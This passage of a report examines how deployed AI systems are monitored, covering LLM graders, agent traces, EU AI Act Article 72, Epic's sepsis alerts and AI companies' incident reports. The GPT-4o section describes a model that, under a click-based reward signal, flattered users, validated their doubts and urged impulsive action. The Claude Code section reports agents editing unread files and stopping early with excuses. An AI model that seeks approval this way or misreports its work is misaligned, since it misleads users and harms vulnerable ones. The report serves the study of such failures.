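| SageMaker Clarify | One scheduled window | Lasting gaps in small groups |
| Narla's CUSUM | The run of recent windows with an excess | Gaps barely above the standard |
| Henzinger and colleagues' monitors | Every decision since the start | A recent change after a long fair period |
| FairMon | A window or the full history, as the user chooses | Anything the user's rules don't cover |

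### Language models and agents

A bank eventually learns whether a loan was repaid. If a customer asks the bank's chatbot whether to repay a loan early, however, several answers may be good, and no later record will show which was best. Operators can still chart response times, costs and error messages, but they need another way to measure the quality of the answers.

Many have a second language model grade the answers for correctness, relevance or safety. The resulting chart can be far from the true rate. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's answers are bad, and the grader flags 90% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. It will flag 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85% of all answers, and only about 15% of those will really be bad. If the true rate doubles to 2%, the chart rises only from 5.85% to 6.7%. An operator who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

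true rate = (flagged share − 5%) / (90% − 5%).

The operator measures these error rates using a sample of answers that people have labelled, and has to measure them again whenever the chatbot's style or the grader changes. If the supplier updates the grading model, the chart may jump even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The operator could detect this by regrading a fixed set of labelled answers every week.

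Operators also need human reviewers to read a large random sample of unflagged answers, because reviewers who read only flagged answers can't discover what the grader misses. In this example, the grader flags 5,850 of 100,000 answers a week, including 900 of the 1,000 bad ones. If reviewers read 100 unflagged answers and find nothing wrong, up to 3% of the unflagged answers, or about 2,800, could still be bad.

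When a chatbot looks up documents before it answers, the operator has to grade the search and the answer separately. If the model accurately summarised an outdated price list, a better model wouldn't help.

An agent, which can take actions as well as write, leaves a longer record called a trace. Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent to move a payment from the 1st to the 15th. The trace shows that the agent looked up the account, read the rules, sent a command to the payment system and wrote a confirmation. The confirmation could be polite and clear even if the agent had changed the wrong loan or never sent the command. Naveed and colleagues point out that even a correct final answer can hide endless loops, unnecessary tool calls and unsafe actions.

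Some parts of a trace are easier to check than a chatbot's advice because they have a right answer. For example, a simple rule can test whether the account number in a command belongs to the customer, and the software can block the command if it doesn't. The dashboard can chart blocked commands, failed tool calls and the number of steps per task. A rise from four steps to nine may mean that the agent has begun to repeat itself, or that customers are asking for harder things.

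Faults can start in the data, the model, the agent's steps, the servers or the way the business uses the results. None of the 94 sources in the review describes monitoring all five, and only eight describe monitoring four of them.

Traces and conversations may contain medical details, passwords and other people's names. An operator can delete this information, keep logs for a shorter time, or let a model read the conversations and show staff only the totals. Each measure protects customers but makes some faults harder to find, as Anthropic learned in 2025 when its privacy controls slowed a search for bugs. If the bank removes account numbers from its logs, for example, nobody can check later whether the agent changed the right loan.

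### What Article 72 asks of providers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes this kind of monitoring a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Article 72 places the duty on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A bank that builds its own loan model therefore has this duty, but if it buys the model, the duty falls on the supplier, which may need the bank's data to fulfil it.

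The provider must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. It must collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's life and use them to check that the system still meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which defines the purpose of monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action and requires a written plan as part of the technical documentation. Banks and other financial institutions that already have monitoring under financial law may add the new elements to it if the protection is equivalent.

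Article 72 does not require a specific chart, threshold or time window, so a provider could probably comply with monthly reports and no dashboard. The provider also doesn't have to publish the results, so outsiders may learn little from them.

A separate article requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so an alarm about unequal approvals could lead to a report if an investigation confirmed unlawful discrimination.

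In July 2026, the European Union postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date, which still covers Article 72 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for stand-alone systems, including credit scoring |
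| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter but not Article 72, which is in a later chapter. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert accordingly lists the monitoring duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products, in its timeline *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*. But the postponed sections determine which systems are high-risk and set the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check, so the duty will probably have little practical effect for a credit model before December 2027.

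The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template by February 2026, but will now issue guidance instead.

Many systems already in use before the starting date will be exempt from the duty for longer, because the high-risk rules apply to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A bank could therefore keep using an old loan model without the monitoring that the Act would require for a new one, even though the old model has had more time to drift.

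## Whether dashboards catch failures

The EU's monitoring duty is based on the assumption that operators who watch a system will find its faults in time to correct them. This requires an alarm to go off, someone to work out what it means, and the operator to repair the system. Researchers have published a fair amount about the alarms, less about whether people understand them, and very little about whether systems improve as a result.

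### Few tests on live systems

Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present a monitoring method or tool. Most offer no evidence that it works.

| Evidence offered | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| A test on stored data | 22 |
| A controlled study with practitioners | 2 |
| A test on a live system | 9 |

The 45 tools without an evaluation may still be good. All but three of these sources are vendors' web pages and other non-academic material, which seldom report experiments. The review also left out methods tested only on benchmarks or in simulations, so it is a poor guide to how well drift detectors work in the laboratory.

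Naveed and colleagues do not list separately what the nine live tests measured. Across all the evaluations, the usual measures were accuracy, speed and data quality, and few covered the effects on staff or business results. In one live test, LinkedIn's engineers ran AlerTiger on most of the company's models for over a year. They reported that it found several faults and that repairing them improved business results. The test followed faults from alarm to repair, but it had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many faults AlerTiger missed or which ones the engineers would have found anyway. Another live test covered Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block attempts to get dangerous information from a chatbot. On real traffic, Anthropic measured mainly the side effects. The chatbot's refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running it took 23.7% more computing.

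The evidence is weakest for generative AI. Of the 50 sources on it, 33 are websites for monitoring tools. The vendor Coralogix claims that over 4,000 teams use its product, but wide use doesn't show that the product finds faults. Sentry's claim that its customers resolve incidents 20–30% faster is more relevant, but without a published evaluation, readers can't tell what Sentry compared.

Fairness gets less attention in the review than drift, safety or server performance. Only four sources describe gaps in monitoring fairness and other ethical matters as a challenge, while 17 offer a method for some part of that monitoring. Naveed and colleagues suspect that fairness gets less attention because ideas of what to monitor are narrow, not because the problem has been solved.

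### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals provide more detailed evidence, because their records eventually show which patients were ill. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model to detect sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to have sepsis, and raises alarms. People found that the model was unreliable, and how they found out is relevant to monitoring.

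Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a patient who gets sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't, and guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

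| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had also noticed many of the sepsis cases it flagged. Only 183 of the stays with an alert, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

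The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from the choice of ground truth. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis and treated a clinician's intervention as the start of the illness. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the intervention. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. A hospital dashboard that used Epic's definition could therefore have shown a good score every month.

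A later study shows how much the timing matters. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of the model on 77,000 patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, but only 62% of the time when they counted just the predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the figure was 53%, little better than chance. The model was probably picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests and drugs they ordered.

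The results also varied between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where patients had more sepsis, more cancer and more conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital therefore needs to check such a model on its own patients. In a national survey that Paige Nong and colleagues published in 2025, only 61% of the US hospitals that used predictive models had checked their accuracy locally, and 44% had checked them for bias.

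### The jump in alerts during the pandemic

In spring 2020, the mix of patients in hospitals changed within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from Epic's sepsis model before and after each hospital's first case of COVID-19. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
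|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share in the last column rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept healthier patients away. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14% (953 of 6,634), so the patients who remained or arrived were also setting off more alerts.

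The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. A simple chart of the share of patients with alerts would probably have shown the change by the second week, but it could not have shown whether the alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy either, and many of these patients were dangerously ill, so some alerts may have been correct. The researchers point out that even a correct alert might have been unhelpful, since hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. Someone who knew the ward had to decide whether to keep the alerts.

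### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients, and the new version did better at every site.

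The best cut-off differed widely between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set its alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, on a scale from 0 to 100. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. At Michigan, 30% of the sepsis cases were left out of the test because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in that situation.

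False alarms remained common. At the 60% setting, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Because the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, one patient can set off many alerts. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first would reduce their number but not make them more accurate.

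The same repetition makes AUC figures hard to compare. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the revised model when each patient is counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction is counted separately. In the first calculation, a patient needs only one high score to count as caught, even if the other scores that week were low. A dashboard that shows an AUC without showing whether it was calculated per patient or per prediction could therefore make the same model look good or poor.

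Wong and colleagues also compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond what they would expect from each group's rate of sepsis. But they compared AUCs, and two groups with the same AUC can still have different shares of missed cases at a single cut-off. A hospital that wants to know whether its alerts miss sepsis more often in Black patients has to chart the share of missed cases by race.

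By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study. They may have had reasons to keep it, such as the work of switching, but published evidence of a fault evidently did not lead every operator to replace the model.

The 2026 study did not measure whether fewer patients died. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. This association could partly reflect other improvements in care. The paper covers many kinds of alert, so it doesn't show that Epic's model saves lives.

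### When treatment changes the outcome

A dashboard that compares predictions with outcomes can also understate a model's accuracy once doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of those cases, the records will show only 20. The share of alerts counted as correct falls from 40% to 20%, although the model is as good as before and the patients are better off.

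Automatic retraining could then do damage, because the new model would learn that patients like these are at low risk. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They took models that predict death and retrained them on outcomes that treatment had changed. After a single retraining, models set to catch 90% of deaths were worse at recognising patients who would survive.

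Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 study, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with a mild infection and unrelated organ trouble, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider a large effect unlikely because the rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched to the new version. This only partly answers the concern, because the hospitals had used alerts from the first version until then. If those alerts had already inflated the number of cases, the rate could have stayed the same.

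A shadow run is the cleanest remedy because nobody acts on the model's scores. The four health systems could not do this with both versions because they relied on the alerts for care. A hospital could instead withhold alerts for a random group of patients, as in an A/B test, but it would need good reason to think these patients would be no worse off.

Monitors that track only inputs avoid the problem of altered outcomes, but they can't show whether a change does harm. In 2024 Ali Kore and colleagues applied drift detectors to chest X-rays from Toronto. The detectors picked up the arrival of COVID-19, but the accuracy of the model that read the X-rays hardly changed. In 2025 Vallijah Subasri and colleagues got a more encouraging result with stored records of about 143,000 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Whenever a drift alarm went off, they retrained a model that predicts death in hospital,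 and its predictions during the pandemic improved. The study tested both the alarm and the retraining, but no doctor acted on the new predictions, so it left out the complication that Vaid's team had simulated, in which doctors' actions alter the outcomes.

### The people who read the charts

People can misread a chart even when it contains the right information. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools that chart how a model reaches its predictions, and surveyed another 197. They had planted faults in the data, such as replacing the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, so that the chart showed a sudden jump in predicted income at that age. One participant noticed the jump, could not explain it, and accepted it because the chart showed it so clearly. Few participants could correctly describe what the charts meant, and many trusted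 them too much. The tools were for building models rather than monitoring live systems, but monitoring dashboards often contain the same kind of chart, and their readers may have less training.

Showing people how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some participants saw how the model weighed each feature of the flat, and others saw only its prediction. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at guessing what it would predict. But people who saw the workings were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information. An operator that adds explanations to a dashboard should therefore test whether they help staff find more faults, not just whether staff like them.

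Engineers also have to decide which alarms to act on. Shreya Shankar and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who run machine-learning systems, and alarm fatigue was a common complaint. One engineer said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. That figure comes from one person and may not hold across the industry, but poor alerts are a widespread problem. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 sources report badly chosen thresholds or too many alarms, although 19 offer ways to improve them.

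Researchers have rarely tested directly whether a monitoring display helps. The review draws on interviews with 126 practitioners and surveys of 720, but these record what people think of monitoring, not whether they found faults faster with one screen than with another.

### From alarm to repair

The difficulty mentioned most often in the reviewed sources is finding the cause of a problem. It appears in 31 of them, but few offer help with it. If a hospital's alerts double, staff can't tell from the chart whether the patients are sicker, a laboratory has changed its units or a software update has altered the model. Most of the automatic responses in the review either block a bad output or retrain the model, without first finding out what went wrong.

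Unclear responsibility is a close second, with 30 sources. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the same complaint from NIST's workshops, where one participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Participants also asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Rao and colleagues collected experts' views and published research but did not test any monitoring methods.

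The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, was also still looking for methods. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect when performance changes and what should trigger a response.

Naveed and colleagues propose a more demanding test, in which researchers plant known faults in a system and track what happens. A hospital could switch a laboratory value to the wrong unit in a copy of its sepsis model, then record whether an alarm goes off, how long staff take to trace the fault to the laboratory, and whether their repair restores the original scores without causing a new fault. It could repeat the test with two versions of the dashboard to see which one helps.

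## Incident reports from AI companies

The companies' reports on the faults that users noticed in ChatGPT and Claude in 2025 and 2026 show when each fault began, which checks missed it and how long the repair took. A test with deliberately planted faults would give some of the same information, though nobody planted these.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as seeking approval with answers that look better to the people judging them but are not better. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

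OpenAI had checked the update in four ways.

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, but none of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | High scores, mainly on harm by malicious users |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on tests by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had A/B tested several versions of ChatGPT. Users preferred the answers from one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the A/B results.

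The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, but three employees told the journalists that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. If they are right, the problem was more OpenAI's decision to overrule the people who had noticed than a missing test.

Thumbs-up clicks could not expose the flattery because they record only whether a user liked an answer. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Someone who asked in earnest might well click thumbs-up, and would learn that the advice was bad only after losing money. Counting how often people return, which Kohavi and Longbotham recommend for search engines, didn't help either, because HH did well on that measure too.

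OpenAI had also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the model's training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers with several such signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the click signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal in this way. It then used the same kind of clicks to judge the A/B test, so a good result was weak evidence that the model had improved.

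After the launch, OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days. On the night of Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that late-March version was one of the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic, but the company wanted to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI didn't release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH probably accounts for few of them, because it was in general use for only a few days, and the cases alone don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises.

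OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to give hands-on tests more weight, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even subtle changes. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A test for sycophancy was feasible, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

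### Three technical faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the company's faults in August and September 2025 to the servers and software that run its models, not to training.

| Fault | Began | Repaired | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
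| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| The likeliest next word sometimes disappeared | 25 or 26 August | 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. It began affecting more requests on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributes work among its servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A rare fault can affect many people. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, about a third of people who send 50 requests will encounter it. In practice, a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

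The second fault could put a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. The third was in a shortcut for finding likely words. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for an error that sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and the workaround also hid this fault. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause of the error. The third fault was harder to find because the same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and the fault could come or go depending on whether debugging tools were on.

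Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and a first release to a small group. They missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A programming agent may write a wrong line and correct it later, and a benchmark that scores only the finished program will still count the task as solved.

Anthropic also said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Suppose Claude normally solves 80% of test tasks but only 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, its average falls by 0.16 percentage points. By the usual rule for A/B tests, engineers would need a million tasks before the change and a million after it to detect that drop. If 16% of requests were affected, they would need 2,500 before and 2,500 after. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take only about 80 tasks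 on each, but engineers would first have to suspect that the servers were the problem.

Privacy controls slowed the search for the cause. They limit when Anthropic's engineers may look at conversations, especially ones that users haven't sent in as feedback, so the engineers lacked examples they needed to reproduce the faults. Users' reports of bad answers may help engineers find a cause but, like other volunteered data, can't show how common a fault is. Software can also search for a known symptom without anyone reading the conversations. Anthropic added such a test for unexpected characters to its release process, though it wouldn't detect a wrong answer written in fluent English.

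The company promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on its live systems, and better tools for investigating feedback without giving up users' privacy.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, users began to complain about Claude again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the products built around its models. The API was unaffected, so testing the models directly through it would not have revealed these faults.

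| Change | Began | Reversed or repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort of medium instead of high | 4 March | 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's break | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. In its tests, the medium setting had produced slightly less intelligent work with much shorter waits, and the company wrongly expected users to prefer the shorter waits. Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the choice more visible, but this was poor evidence that they liked it, since many people never change a default.

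The second change was meant to make Claude Code delete its old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting its reasoning on every later turn, so it continued working without a record of why it had made earlier edits. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

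The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final answer. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic didn't publish the margin of error or the number of evaluations. A single low result among many could be luck, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely.

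Because the changes affected different users at different times, the complaints didn't point to one cause. At first, Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

### What users' own records showed

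Some users had stronger evidence than their own impressions. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, whom vibecodehq describes as a senior director at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Vanik, 2026) contains a version of the text, which Claude wrote from the logs.

Between 30 January and 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files per edit. The ratio fell to 2.8 over the next three weeks and to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files Claude had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. These measures are useful because they come from recorded actions rather than anyone's opinion of the code.

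Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied publicly. His replies and the later company report confirm only part of the analysis.

| Claim in the analysis | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| Claude reasoned less from February | Cherny named two changed defaults that could have contributed |
| The decline coincided with a change that hid Claude's reasoning | Cherny said this changed only the display |
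| Reasoning varied with the load on Anthropic's servers | Not confirmed; the company said it never intentionally degrades its models |
| Claude read fewer files before editing | The company report neither confirms nor disputes the figures |

Most of the fall in reading came before 4 March, so the three changes in Anthropic's report can't explain it. One possible cause is "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason and which Anthropic made the default on 9 February. Anthropic's report doesn't list it among the causes. When a user later submitted five transcripts, Cherny found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and had been correct on turns with deep reasoning. The team was still investigating, and five transcripts from a dissatisfied user can't show how often this happened.

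The users' work had changed too. In February they ran one to three sessions at a time, and by early March they ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. Some of the new projects may have needed less reading. The percentages imply that the good period contained about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the bad one. The analysis also reports that a program for catching premature stopping and excuses went off 173 times after 8 March and never before that date. But the users wrote the program in response to those behaviours, so it may have recorded nothing earlier simply because it didn't exist yet.

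### User complaints as an alarm

| Incident | First known warning | From first complaints to first repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Expert testers, before launch | About two days |
| Claude, 2025 | Users | About four weeks |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Users | About a month |

OpenAI fixed GPT-4o quickly, partly because everyone had the same faulty model and anyone could recognise the flattery in a single answer. Claude's faults were intermittent, and a bad answer from a faulty server looks much like an ordinary mistake.

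Complaints can also increase without a single large fault. In autumn 2025, users reported that OpenAI's programming agent Codex was getting worse, although the company's main product measures showed no problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a week-long investigation found several small causes. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the agent switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, which was happening in more sessions.

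The investigation made user complaints more useful as evidence. OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it, and began sorting more than 100 reports a day. It also moved its employees to the same setup as customers. The investigation still missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, a user, dates this fault to a release on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. Programs started by Codex could receive different settings from those in the user's own shell, and Fitch explains that they fell back to other behaviour without an obvious error message. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed the next day.

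Complaints are least useful for detecting faults that users enjoy. One of the first signs of ChatGPT's sycophancy came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people having "incredible conversations" with it. A system that counted complaints would have ignored these emails or recorded them as praise.

### Later faults and the promised remedies

OpenAI soon had another problem with a reward signal, which made its models keep mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. When OpenAI checked for verbal habits, it found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, but this did not seem alarming at the time. The company found the cause only after GPT-5.4 appeared the following March. A reward for the optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers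 that mentioned such creatures, and the habit had spread to other answers.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. A chart of goblin mentions by personality would have shown this immediately, but nobody had a reason to make one. The sycophancy tests OpenAI had promised can't be expected to catch a different quirk, but employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began hands-on testing of GPT-5.5 in Codex. That model had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to suppress the goblin mentions.

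After the Codex investigation, OpenAI also promised a permanent team to monitor the agent's performance in real use. In September 2026, users complained about the quality of its Astra model. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) reports that Tibo announced several repairs. An optional experiment had made the model stop early or answer old messages for roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, and some misconfigured engines had measurably lowered quality for a small part of the traffic. OpenAI confirmed the problems after working with users, so its monitoring had apparently not been enough to identify them. Tibo didn't say in the announcement how long the problems had lasted.

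In 2025, Anthropic promised to run continuous evaluations on its live systems, but this didn't prevent the Claude Code faults of 2026, possibly because the new faults were in a different layer. For example, a test that starts a fresh session for each task would never trigger a bug that appears only after an hour's break. In April 2026, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. It also promised broad evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and slower rollouts of any change that might make the model less capable.

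### Failures missing from the reports

Published incident reports can't show how often monitoring works. If a company has 100 faults in a year and its dashboards catch 95 before users notice, the public may read only about the other five, in which case every published report would describe a failure of monitoring. The reports also leave out faults that neither the company nor its users notice. For outsiders to estimate a detection rate, the company would have to publish a log of every fault it found and how it found each one.

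Companies also decide what goes into a report, and outsiders can't check figures such as the 0.8% of requests reported as misrouted. In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI called the restored version more balanced and left out Altman's criticism of it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes a complaint that Claude Code hands some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expect, which Anthropic's 2026 report didn't address. A user watching the screen may spot a worse answer, but in an automated process the error can pass through several more steps before anyone notices.

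The companies' public status pages mostly report faults other than worse answers. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from 27 November, concerned requests that failed with an error. A month earlier, the first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) did not give a cause or the number of users affected.
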